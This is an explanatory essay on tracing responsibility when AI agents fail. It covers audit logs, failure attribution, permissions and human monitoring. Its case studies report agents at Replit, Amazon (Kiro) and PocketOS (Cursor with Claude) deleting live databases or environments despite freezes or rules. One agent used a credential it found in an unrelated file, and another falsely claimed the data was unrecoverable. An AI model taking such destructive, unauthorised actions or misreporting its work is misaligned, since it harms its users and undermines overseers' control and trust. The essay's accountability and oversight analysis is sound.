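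*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) compares how well different kinds of system can supply six types of evidence about a decision, including its context, its logic and any human override. A program that follows fixed rules supplies five of the six by design. Systems of delegating agents fully supply none. Solozobov attributes this to decisions spread over many steps, evidence scattered across companies, and uncertainty about who is responsible for what. He scored the types of system by analysis against his own scheme, not by testing real products, so the result is best read as a warning that record-keeping designed for a single decision does not suit agents.

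### What an auditor needs to establish

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out what a record must contain before anyone can judge an agent's behaviour from it. They write the result of an audit as a verdict with five parts:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here *s* is the action, *c* is its context, *ν* is whether it complied with a stated rule, *r* is the component or chain of components responsible, and *σ* is the guarantee that nobody has altered the record. In the Hale case, *s* would be the email with its attachment, *c* the search that preceded it, *ν* a violation of the rule about discussing bookings, *r* the path from the stranger's request through the agents to the mail server, and *σ* whatever protected the logs.

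Each part requires its own kind of evidence, which Nian and colleagues call a dimension of auditability. They give two metrics for each.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Action coverage rate: share of relevant actions that appear in the record. Record fidelity: share of the required fields that survive for each recorded action |
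| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Lifecycle phase coverage: share of the phases of a run that the record covers. Gap burden: how much of the run is missing |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Structural policy decidability rate: share of rules that the record can settle. Audit detection latency: time from a violation to its discovery |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Attribution completeness: share of actions with a full chain. Attribution chain depth: average length of the recovered chains |
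| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Integrity strength: a level from 0 to 3. Verification cost: time and computing power needed to check the record |

A system can do well on one dimension and badly on another. A log that records every database call but omits the queries and results has high coverage and low fidelity. Lifecycle coverage concerns events such as retries and approvals. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, rewrites the message, and gets a human to approve the new version. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent fixed a problem or found a way around the check.

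The paper counts a run as auditable if seven of its ten metrics meet thresholds chosen for the deployment. The other three (detection latency, chain depth and verification cost) describe how slow or difficult the audit is. The paper gives no guidance on setting the thresholds, so for now a company could pass by choosing low ones.

Their central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This holds for any forum that must find out what happened before it judges. The claim is too strong for compensation, since a law could make operators pay for certain harms without proof of how they happened.

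### One missing field

Policy checkability applies to rules that a program could check, such as "this tool requires prior approval from the user". Against a given record, such a rule has three possible results: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the record cannot settle the matter. Nian and colleagues write the third result as ⊥ and prove when it must occur. Let *F* be the set of fields needed to decide a rule π, let *S* be the recorded steps that could supply them, and let *L* be the log. Then

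if some field *f* in *F* is missing from every step in *S*, π(*L*) = ⊥

They admit the result is not deep, since it follows almost directly from what it means to need a field. But it creates a problem for anyone who judges a log by its size.

Suppose the travel company's log contains 200 actions, and an investigator can recover the full chain for 150 of them. Attribution completeness is 150 / 200 = 0.75. Suppose also that the log has no field for approvals. The investigator then cannot check any approval rule, even for the 150 actions with a full chain. If four of the company's ten rules concern approval, the share of rules the investigator can check from the log is at most 6 / 10 = 0.6, and logging more actions in the same format would not raise it. The company cannot add the approval information afterwards, because nobody recorded it at the time.

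The 0.75 can also be too high if the log is incomplete. If the agent took 250 relevant actions and 50 of them are missing from the log, the share with a full chain is only 150 / 250 = 0.60. The investigator can't identify the missing 50 from the log alone and would have to find them in someone else's records, such as the email provider's.

### Trusting the log

All of this assumes that nobody has changed the log. Nian and colleagues rank the protection of records in four levels:

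- Level 0: people can edit entries without anyone noticing.
- Level 1: the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography binds them together.
- Level 2: a hash chain links the entries.
- Level 3: digital signatures let an outsider check the entries without relying on the original system.

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint that changes completely if the data changes. In a hash chain, the fingerprint *h* of each entry *e* depends on the fingerprint before it:

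hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If someone edits entry 40, its fingerprint no longer matches the one that went into entry 41, and every later link breaks too. But someone who controls the whole log can edit entry 40 and then recompute everything after it. A signature prevents this only if that person does not hold the signing key, so even at level 3 it matters who keeps the key. No level protects against an operator who never records an action.

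### Is better logging practical?

Nian and colleagues offer three sets of evidence, all from tools that members of their own group built. A scan of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, of which the scanner rated 269 critical. In 64% of the findings, an agent's tool accepted unchecked input from the language model. The scan didn't measure auditability, but it suggests that projects with unchecked inputs and weak authentication probably don't produce reliable records either.

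The evidence on delay is stronger. Their program Aegis sits between the model and its tools. It allows each call, blocks it or refers it to a human, then writes a signed, hash-chained record of the decision. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call, compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a language model typically takes to respond. It stopped all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The added delay is therefore a weak reason not to keep records of this quality. However, Aegis only partly solves the problem of delegation, because it reliably records the component that made the call but not the whole chain of requests behind it.

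The third tool deals with missing logs. While agents write, it uses secret keys to slightly bias their choice of words, so that an auditor with the keys can later work out which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) correctly. In a harder test that removed every agent identifier, its agent-level accuracy fell to between 22% and 24%, while the methods it was compared with reached at most about 4%. The tool works only if someone installed it beforehand. It also can't repair an altered record or check whether an agent followed a rule.

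Nian and colleagues have not yet audited a deployed system all the way from the first action to a verdict in all five parts. Their three experiments show that some of the pieces work separately.

### Finding the agent that went wrong

Even with a complete log, someone has to find the step that caused the failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could do this. They built a benchmark called Who&When from the logs of 127 multi-agent systems. It contains 184 failures to answer questions, many of which required web research.

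They define a decisive error by a counterfactual. Let Z be 1 if the system fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ be the run as it happened. An error by agent *i* at step *t* is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0

where τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ is the run with that step corrected and the later steps adjusted to follow from it. If several errors qualify, the benchmark counts the earliest. This is a reasonable convention for debugging, but a court might well care more about a later agent that could easily have caught the mistake.

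Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures by hand, or 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed them. The models did much worse. The best results were 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for naming the right step, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

Naming the agent that failed is easier than naming the step, because an agent may act many times in one run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that a method can choose the wrong step and still get credit for naming the right agent if that agent took both steps. The difference matters to an investigator because "the bookings agent failed" gives little idea of what to fix.

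Scores improved considerably in 2026. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to reconstruct which steps relied on which earlier ones. The method marks suspicious steps, traces where each problem came from and where it spread, and then looks for the correction that would have rescued the task. In one example, a system had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent correctly retrieved a table at step 12, another overlooked the film *Demon Slayer* in it at step 16, and the system gave the wrong count at step 19. The method correctly traced the failure to step 16.

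On Who&When, DeFA named the right agent in up to 72.3% of cases and the right step in up to 52.7%, ahead of the seven methods it was compared with. Better models account for part of the progress. One of the simple methods from 2025 has the model repeatedly choose which half of the log contains the mistake. With a 2026 model, it reached 64.1% for agents and 37.5% for steps. The comparison across years is rough because Zhang and colleagues averaged runs in which the model had the correct answer to the task with runs in which it did not.

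DeFA's highest scores, 85.4% for agents and 80.3% for steps, come from text cases in Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark with planted errors. Planted errors seem to be easier to find. A model given the whole log and asked to find the mistake identified the right step about 70% of the time on Pro, but less than 18% on the original benchmark. The data may also reveal where the errors were planted. *BLADE* (2026), another attribution method, guards against this in its tests by removing data that reveals those locations and by withholding the correct answers.

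An investigator could use such a tool to decide where to look first. It would be weak evidence in a dispute, because it still misses the exact step in nearly half of natural failures. It also needs a log of the whole run, which no outsider had in the Rathbun case. In these experiments, "responsible" describes an agent that caused the failure, not the person or company that must answer for it.

### Identifying agents and the people behind them

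*Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends that each agent and each human in a chain sign all messages with a decentralised identifier, which does not depend on a central registry. A recipient could then confirm which identity sent a request and that nobody had altered it on the way.

In the Rathbun case, the stable identifier crabby-rathbun let Shambaugh reconstruct 59 hours of activity. But it didn't lead to a person, and it stayed the same when the operator changed models. An identifier would have to point to the model and settings in use at the time to show which system acted, and to a verified owner to help find a liable party. Shambaugh therefore called for rules on operator liability and traceable ownership that platforms would have to enforce. Without such enforcement, one person could create any number of unconnected identities, which *Intelligent AI Delegation* lists as a threat to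 its own scheme.

Mih, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Accountability*, divide the problem into questions that different parties can answer separately. They submitted the proposal in July 2026 as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. It is an individual submission with no formal standing, and it expires in January 2027 unless they renew it. The four questions are:

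- CAN: did the agent have permission to act?
- WHO: which accountable human authorised this exact action?
- WHAT: what did the agent actually do?
- AUDIT: did the software around the agent enforce its rules correctly?

Each answer is a separate record, and all four contain the same fingerprint of the action. An auditor can use this fingerprint to match the records without trusting one company for everything. A match shows that the records concern the same action, but not that any of them is true.

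So far the draft works out only the WHO question in detail. A named person signs the exact action before it happens. A program that checks the signature must reject approvals added afterwards, approvals reused for another action, and two approvals from one person posing as two. It must also report separately whether the signature is valid and whether the recipient trusts the signer. Under such a system, Rathbun's attack would have either carried the operator's signature or visibly lacked one. But nobody could have made the operator use the system, and the draft does not address people who refuse to keep records. It also leaves the agent's identity to a possible later addition, so even complete answers to all four questions might not establish which system acted.

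The draft's most useful distinction is between self-attested and anchored records. The agent or its operator signs and keeps a self-attested record, so whoever holds the key can rewrite the record and sign it again. For an anchored record, the operator also registers the record's fingerprint with an outside transparency service, which issues a receipt. If the operator later rewrites the record and signs it again, the new version will not match the receipt.

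### Firebreaks in the chain

Contracts can reduce how much anyone has to trace. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes how liability would normally move along a chain in which A delegates to B and B delegates to C. If C's mistake costs A money, A claims from B under their contract, and B then claims from C under theirs. B also has to check C's work and send A signed proof of the check. In a long chain, compensation can stop at any party that has disappeared, run out of money or lost its records.

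The firebreak mentioned earlier, where an agent must either accept liability for everything downstream or ask the user for new authority, would shorten this process. If the company behind B accepts liability for everything after it, the user only needs to identify that company, not the agent five handovers away that made the mistake. B's company still needs records to recover its loss from C and to prevent a repeat. The proposal calls for stricter firebreaks before irreversible actions, such as deleting a database or sending an email outside the company. In the Hale case, one would come just before the agent sent the attachment.

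Firebreaks work best for people inside the chain. Shambaugh had no contract with the operator, the model companies or anyone else involved, and neither did the Martin Hale whose passport number leaked. Outsiders would benefit only if the law or the contract let them claim directly against the company that accepted the liability.

### Legal duties to keep logs

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. Developers and deployers must each keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. These requirements were originally due to start in August 2026 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring. An amendment agreed in 2026 postponed that date to 2 December 2027, and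 set 2 August 2028 for AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as toys and lifts.

A six-month minimum would bar the seller in the Hale example from deleting alert records after a week. But an agent that answers a travel company's email would probably not count as high-risk, nor would one that fixes bugs in charting software. The Act also leaves the contents of the log largely open. It lists specific fields only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, and it does not require hash chains or signatures. A company could therefore meet the duty to log without recording the one field that an approval rule needs.

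### The privacy objection

Full logs also create a privacy risk. A complete record of the Hale incident would contain the home address and passport number that the agent leaked, so the travel company would be storing another copy that could be stolen. Auditors want every field that might matter, but European data-protection law requires organisations to hold no more personal data than they need.

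Nian and colleagues reply that this is a reason to design records better rather than give up on them. A company can limit its records to the actions and fields that its rules require, redact or encrypt the rest, and store fingerprints instead of content. Mih and colleagues recommend registering only a fingerprint with the outside service and leaving the content with the operator. They also warn that a fingerprint shared across several records lets people link those records, and suggest separate identifiers where nobody needs the link.

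These measures help, but each has a drawback. Anyone can recover a short, predictable value such as a passport number from a plain fingerprint by trying every possibility, so the company has to mix in secret random data before computing the fingerprint. If the company deletes the content and keeps only the fingerprint, it can no longer show an auditor what the agent sent. Nian and colleagues say they have not established which privacy measures leave a record good enough for an audit. The conflict between privacy and auditing is mild for some rules. Checking whether someone approved an attachment requires the time, the approver and a fingerprint of the file, but not the passport number inside it. Checking whether the agent sent the right person's itinerary is harder, because the auditor needs some way to tell the two Martin Hales apart.

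## What constraints was the system under, and who set them?

Once the records show which system acted, an investigator can ask what should have prevented the outcome. In the Hale case, a written instruction forbade the email, but the agent's permissions allowed it.

An instruction limits an agent only as far as the model follows it. Permissions are enforced by other software, which checks each request and refuses those the agent has no right to make, whatever the model has written. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a book-length review of how to run such agents, states that "Authority, not instruction, defines blast radius", where the blast radius is everything that one mistake can affect before someone has to authorise something new. A warning in the agent's instructions may make a mistake less likely, but it does not reduce the blast radius.

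Other limits are physical or contractual. An agent on a computer with no network connection cannot send email at all. A contract can't physically stop an agent, though it may settle who pays afterwards. Developers, deployers and users can each set limits of every kind:

| Set by | Instruction | Enforced permission | Physical or contractual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Built-in text telling the agent to avoid irreversible commands | A default that makes the agent wait for approval before it acts | Terms of service that forbid certain uses |
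| Deployer | "Discuss a booking only with the person who made it" | An account that can read customer records but not delete them | Backups on a disconnected machine |
| User | "Change nothing until Monday" | A setting that requires approval for chosen commands | A separate computer with no customer data on it |

The law also sets constraints, but they apply to people and companies. Data-protection law could affect what the bookings agent did only if someone at the travel company or its supplier turned it into an instruction or a permission.

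An investigator can use these distinctions to decide whom to question. If a permission was too broad, the investigator should find out who granted it. If the agent broke an instruction, the investigator should find out why nothing enforced it, which usually leads to whoever built or chose the software. Sometimes there is a good reason, since no program can reliably check a rule such as "do not mislead customers". The travel company doesn't have that excuse, because a program could have compared the recipient's address with the one on the booking.

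### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's AI agent, which writes software from users' descriptions. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

Lemkin set the written rules. Fortune (2025) reported that he had declared a "code and action freeze", and SaaStr counted eleven warnings in capital letters. According to SFist (2025), he had also directed the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

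Replit had set the permissions, and they reflected none of these rules. Its apps used one database for both development and live data, and the agent could write to it. Lemkin could not have used permissions to enforce his freeze, because enforcing one was, in SaaStr's words, "simply impossible within Replit's architecture". He could have kept real records out of an unfinished app, but he would have had to know about the shared database. SaaStr raised the question of whether it was at fault, and explained that its team never imagined the two databases were the same one.

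Lemkin blamed the product, asking on X how anyone could use it for real work if it "ignores all orders and deletes your database". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, did not blame Lemkin. He called the deletion "unacceptable", said it "should never be possible" and offered a refund. He also announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones "to prevent this categorically", as Tom's Hardware reported. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent reads live data through a read-only copy, so its permissions now enforce a limit that previously depended on instructions. Replit also added a mode for planning without changing any code, but SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a freeze.

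The agent's explanation is poor evidence. It wrote that it had "panicked", and many news reports repeated the word. It also wrote that nobody could recover the data, but Lemkin then recovered it. As Jarmak points out, an agent generates such reports from the text in its context, so they aren't independent measurements of the system's state. An investigator can learn more from the database's access settings than from asking the agent why it acted.

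### Amazon's Kiro agent

In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had an interruption to Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their spending. It affected one region in mainland China. The Financial Times reported the interruption in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, it lasted 13 hours. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

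Less is public about the rules here than in the Replit case. AWS normally required a second person to approve changes like these, according to the Financial Times. Kiro also requests authorisation before it acts, unless the user configures it otherwise. But AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer who ran them, with the same permissions, and these engineers did not need anyone else's approval. Amazon added that the engineer's permissions were broader than expected. Amazon was the developer, the deployer and the user's employer, so all of these settings were its own. It did not publicly identify who had set up the engineer's role or who had decided that Kiro should inherit it.

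Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable", because engineers had let an agent resolve problems without intervention. The employee was counting a second incident. Amazon called the claim that this incident had affected AWS "entirely false", then told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

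### A token for another purpose

Lemkin knowingly let an agent work on his app, and Amazon's engineers knowingly let Kiro make changes. But in the PocketOS case of April 2026, an agent used a permission that nobody had meant to give it.

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working on a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential problem. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental businesses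 had no record of who they were.

The written rules came from Cursor's built-in instructions and from PocketOS's own project settings. The agent later quoted one of these rules as forbidding destructive commands in git (a program for tracking changes to code) unless the user asked for them. Deleting a cloud volume clearly violates the spirit of that rule, though perhaps not its wording.

The token's permissions set the enforced limit on the system. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and says he had no idea it could delete data. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the token had access to everything in the account, and that Railway did offer narrower tokens but its design "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". Crane had written that Railway had no narrower tokens. The two accounts conflict less than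 they seem to, because Railway's narrower tokens mostly limit where a token works, whereas Crane wanted to limit what it could do. If the domains belonged to the live service, even a token restricted to the live environment might have been able to delete the database.

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and put off the question of the model's developer. Railway accepted part of the blame for its tokens and for how it handled deletions. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but when a program sent the same command, Railway deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since given programs the same 48 hours, and it recovered the data. The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributed the loss partly to a decision to give an agent access to the live system. But by Crane's account, nobody made that decision, and the agent had access because someone left a powerful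 credential where it could read it.

Crane stressed that he was paying for the best model available, and concluded that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing". This is still true of later models. In July 2026, Antipov reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one, and that backups had saved only some of the data.

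### "It was misconfiguration, not AI"

Amazon argued that the Kiro incident could have happened with any developer tool or with manual action, and that AI's involvement was a coincidence. This is partly right, because with narrower access Kiro could not have deleted the environment, however bad its plan. People set that access and can change it, so pointing to it is also more useful than saying that an AI went rogue.

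A case from early 2026 fits the defence better. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website when it began destroying the live site, including a database with years of course data. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) traces the deletion to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which made the live system look like duplicates to clean up. An ordinary script with the same wrong information could have done the same damage. Grigorev blamed himself, and the evidence supports him. Claude Code lets users decide which actions need their approval, and he wrote that he had removed safety checks by letting the agent both make and execute the changes.

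Amazon's defence is weak where it denies that the agent caused the outage. Under the test for causation that Porter and colleagues use, the broad permissions and the agent's choice to delete the environment were both causes, because the outage needed both. Gizmodo noted that a person could have made the same error, but an agent did. An engineer with the same access might have hesitated or asked a colleague before deleting a system that customers were using.

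Calling something a misconfiguration also implies that the settings differed from what the organisation intended. That may be true of the engineer's role, which had broader permissions than expected, but it is harder to believe of the practice of giving AI tools the same access as their operators. If the Financial Times is right, AWS normally gave its tools this access, so the settings matched what AWS intended, and that intention was the mistake. AWS had given an agent a person's permissions without the second approval that normally went with them, and calling this "user error" attributes AWS's choice to the engineer.

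After the incident, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. According to The Decoder, this is hard to reconcile with the claim of simple user error. The change is some evidence against that claim, but it isn't an admission, because companies also add safeguards after ordinary human mistakes. AWS's access policy from before December 2025 would be better evidence. If the policy required narrower rights for agents than for engineers, somebody departed from it. If it didn't cover agents, the responsibility lies with the managers who introduced the tool without deciding what access it should have.

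A similar dispute arose in March 2026, after four serious incidents on Amazon's shopping site in one week. Amazon said that only one involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer had followed bad advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. It added that "our systems allowed" the engineer's error to have a broader impact than it should have, which places some of the fault with the company. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal document that originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss the document. The senior vice president who wrote it also acknowledged that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI, which makes it hard for the company to argue that an individual misapplied them.

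### Inherited permissions

Kiro had its operator's permissions because AWS treated it as part of the operator. The PocketOS agent got its permissions from a file. A sub-agent can also inherit all the access rights of the agent that hands it a task. In each case, the person who first granted the access probably had someone or something else in mind, and the person who started the agent never had to grant anything. An investigator may therefore find no point at which anyone authorised the agent's access. The most reasonable approach is to treat the decision to run an agent under an existing identity as a grant of everything that identity can do, and to hold the deployer accountable for that grant.

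In *The Agent Accountability Stack*, Pan recommends giving each sub-agent its own token, which specifies the operations it may perform, the data it may touch and when the token expires. He argues that in the PocketOS case the agent worked as designed and only its access was wrong. That excuses the developers too easily, since the agent also broke the rules they had written for it. But his remedy would limit the damage whether or not the agent worked as designed. Jarmak adds that an inventory of an agent's permissions must include whatever it can reach through other services, and that no credential available to the agent should be able to delete the backups.

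Narrow permissions have drawbacks. Jarmak cites a company whose agents made poor decisions when they could see too little of the system, and warns that people who face a stream of nearly identical approval requests learn to approve by reflex. She recommends granting permission to read separately from permission to make changes, so that an agent can examine a whole system but change very little of it. The evidence for these points comes from incident reports and companies' own accounts, because Jarmak found no controlled comparison of these practices.

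There is better evidence against the common practice of widening an agent's permissions because it has been finishing its tasks. Jarmak reports a test by Zhou and colleagues (2026), who ran 20 combinations of models and agent software on 328 tasks with planted risks. The agent did something unsafe in 68% of the 6,560 runs, and in nearly all of those it also completed the task. The tasks were built to provoke such behaviour, so the rate is a poor guide to everyday use. But a manager who checked only whether the work got done would have missed almost all of the unsafe runs.

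### Constraints that people remove on purpose

People sometimes remove a constraint deliberately, often for good reasons. A tester may need to see what a system does without a safeguard, or two safeguards may interfere with each other. Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking in its test cars to avoid such interference, and OpenAI reduced some safeguards in tests of its agents.

Someone has to approve each removal and decide what will protect people in the meantime. If nobody writes this down, investigators may later mistake a deliberate choice for an oversight, or the reverse. A temporary exception can also become permanent because nobody remembers to end it. A different record identifies the responsible person for each kind of constraint:

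| What the investigator finds | Record that would show who authorised it |
|---|---|
| An instruction | Dated versions of the text, with the author of each change |
| A permission | The request for the role or token, its purpose and scope, who approved it and when it expires |
| An inherited permission | A link from the agent's run to the identity it used and the person who started it |
| A changed approval setting | The original default, the new setting, and who changed it |
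| A removed safeguard | A signed exception that gives the reason, the substitute protection and the end date |

These records show what people authorised, which may differ from what the software enforced. Jarmak therefore recommends testing each boundary twice. The tester first attempts a forbidden action with the agent's ordinary access and confirms that the system refuses it. The tester then uses the higher level of access to confirm that the intended action works and that related destructive actions still fail. The results apply only to the settings tested, so someone must repeat the tests whenever a role or tool changes.

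Even a good record of who authorised something can omit the most important point, which is whether that person understood what they were authorising. In the PocketOS case, the record would identify Crane, who has said publicly that he created the token, but it would not show whether he understood that a token for managing domains could delete his company's database. To judge that, an investigator would need to know what Railway's website displayed when he created the token.

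## Who was watching, and could they have noticed in time?

Even when an agent's permissions allow it to make a mistake, someone may notice the mistake before it does harm. Nobody had that chance in the PocketOS case, because the deletion took nine seconds. So if a company had appointed a monitor, an investigator must also find out whether that person could have seen the problem and responded before the action took effect.

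People who write about oversight describe the monitor's position in relation to a decision "loop". The terms are easiest to apply when they describe what the person can do before an act takes effect:

| Position | What the person can do beforehand | In the Hale case |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approve or refuse each act, which waits for the answer | A manager approves every attachment |
| On the loop | Watch and step in, but the act goes ahead if the person does nothing | The system holds each email for five minutes so that a manager can cancel it |
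| Out of the loop | Nothing | A manager reads twenty messages every Friday |

The support manager was out of the loop for the leaked email, even though reading the agent's messages was part of the job. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term "over the loop" for people who set a system's objectives and review its overall performance, and so see individual harm late. One person can hold different positions for different acts. If the agent had to ask before refunding money but not before sending email, the manager would be in the loop for refunds and out of it for email. Uber's operator in Tempe was on the loop, because the car kept going unless she intervened.

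### What incident reports can tell us

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) turned these positions into rules for classifying real incidents. They collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and studied the 1,901 that involved a company with US securities filings from both before and after the incident. A language model labelled each incident from its database entry and the linked news articles, and had to support every label with a quotation. A smaller model independently relabelled a tenth of the incidents, and the researchers compared the main model's labels with a human's on 100 of them.

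One question in their codebook is "Who stood between the system's act and the people it harmed?" The possible answers follow an OECD (2021) classification, which has the three positions above and a fourth, "human support", for acts that a person performs with the system as a tool. The coder must first identify the act that caused the harm. The person harmed never counts as the human in the loop, and a company counts as in the loop only if a person reviews each case. If a platform automatically suspends every account above some score, the suspension is therefore out of the loop, however many moderators the platform employs.

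The paper carefully defines who was watching, but it does not report how many of the 1,901 incidents fell into each category or how well the coders agreed on this label. It mainly examines whether companies had warned investors about the kind of harm that occurred, and in half of the incidents they never had.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classified 695 incidents by hand in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. In 453 of them, the user took part in everything the agent produced. In the other 242, the agent took the lead while people delegated, approved or observed. In 60 incidents, the failure was visible but nobody had a meaningful chance to stop it, and the agent was in the lead in 54 of these. At one financial firm, a request that looked like routine administration led an agent to export 45,000 customer records. No one had to approve the export, and the log recorded it only after the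 data had left.

People sometimes missed mistakes even when they were involved at every step. In 152 incidents, errors went undetected until they affected later work or other people, and in 114 of those the user had been involved throughout. Deloitte, for example, delivered an A$440,000 report to the Australian government that contained invented references, which an academic outside the firm spotted after publication.

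Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, examined 336 records of generative AI agents that did something harmful or that researchers had shown could do so. Their figures seem at first to make a strong case for approval steps:

| How the agent worked | Records | Records with actual harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 | 8% |
| Needed approval | 25 | 2 | 8% |
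| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 40 | 24% |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 32 | 54% |

However, 23 of the 25 records of agents that needed approval came from researchers who had reported or demonstrated a flaw, and such records hardly ever have a victim. More than half of the records of fully autonomous agents were real attacks or failures. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted for this difference across their full catalogue of 487 records, the shares became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, and most of the pattern disappeared. Some of the adjusted figures rest on only one or two records, so they don't show that approval is useless either. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

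All of these studies depend on public reports. The databases rely on news coverage, which favours large companies in English-speaking countries. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the databases also define incidents differently and sometimes combine several events in one entry, yet so many harms go unreported that even an inflated count is probably a lower bound. The worst gap for studying monitors is the lack of successes. When a manager cancels a bad email in time, the incident is prevented and nobody writes about it. Kumar and colleagues found no information about how any safeguard had performed in the sources for 390 of the 487 records. Incident reports can therefore show how monitoring fails, but they can't be used to work out how often it fails.

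*When Agents Act Unwatched* examined 63 published descriptions of agents, including research papers and technical documents. Of these, 37 clearly described how the agent's actions were traced, but only 6 clearly described where someone could step in during a task, and only 4 independent checks on the result. Companies may have controls that they don't describe in public, but outsiders can't assume that they do.

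### Why monitors miss mistakes

Monitoring takes several steps, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists as monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. A radiologist, for example, notices that an AI tool has marked a healthy patient's scan as abnormal, judges that this could harm the patient, decides to overrule the tool and corrects the report. A monitor can prevent the harm only if

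time to notice + time to assess + time to decide + time to intervene < time until the act takes effect

In the PocketOS case, the right-hand side was nine seconds. In the Hale case, noticing alone could take a week.

A monitor can also miss a mistake because there is too much work to read. If the travel company's agent sends 400 messages a week and the manager reads 20 chosen at random, the manager has a 5% chance of reading any particular one, and would have to read 360 to raise that to 90%. Better systems do not always need less review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports on two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

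People who do have time to look may still defer to the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms for signs of cancer. Each image appeared beside a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The ratings on ten practice cases were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong. A commercial system would make mistakes less often than this one, which might well make each mistake harder to catch.

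With AI agents, people also tend to check the wrong things. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing defects that produced no error message. They had run generic checks when they needed to look for evidence of particular faults. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes similar habits among experienced developers, who assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. Reading an agent's written reasoning may not help, because it does not always reflect what drove the agent's actions.

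Approval steps have weaknesses too. Wang and colleagues found that an agent can skip the step, and that a company may have left it out for the one operation that mattered. An agent can also inherit the authority of the person who was meant to check it, as Amazon's Kiro did. Jarmak warned that people may approve requests by reflex, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue.

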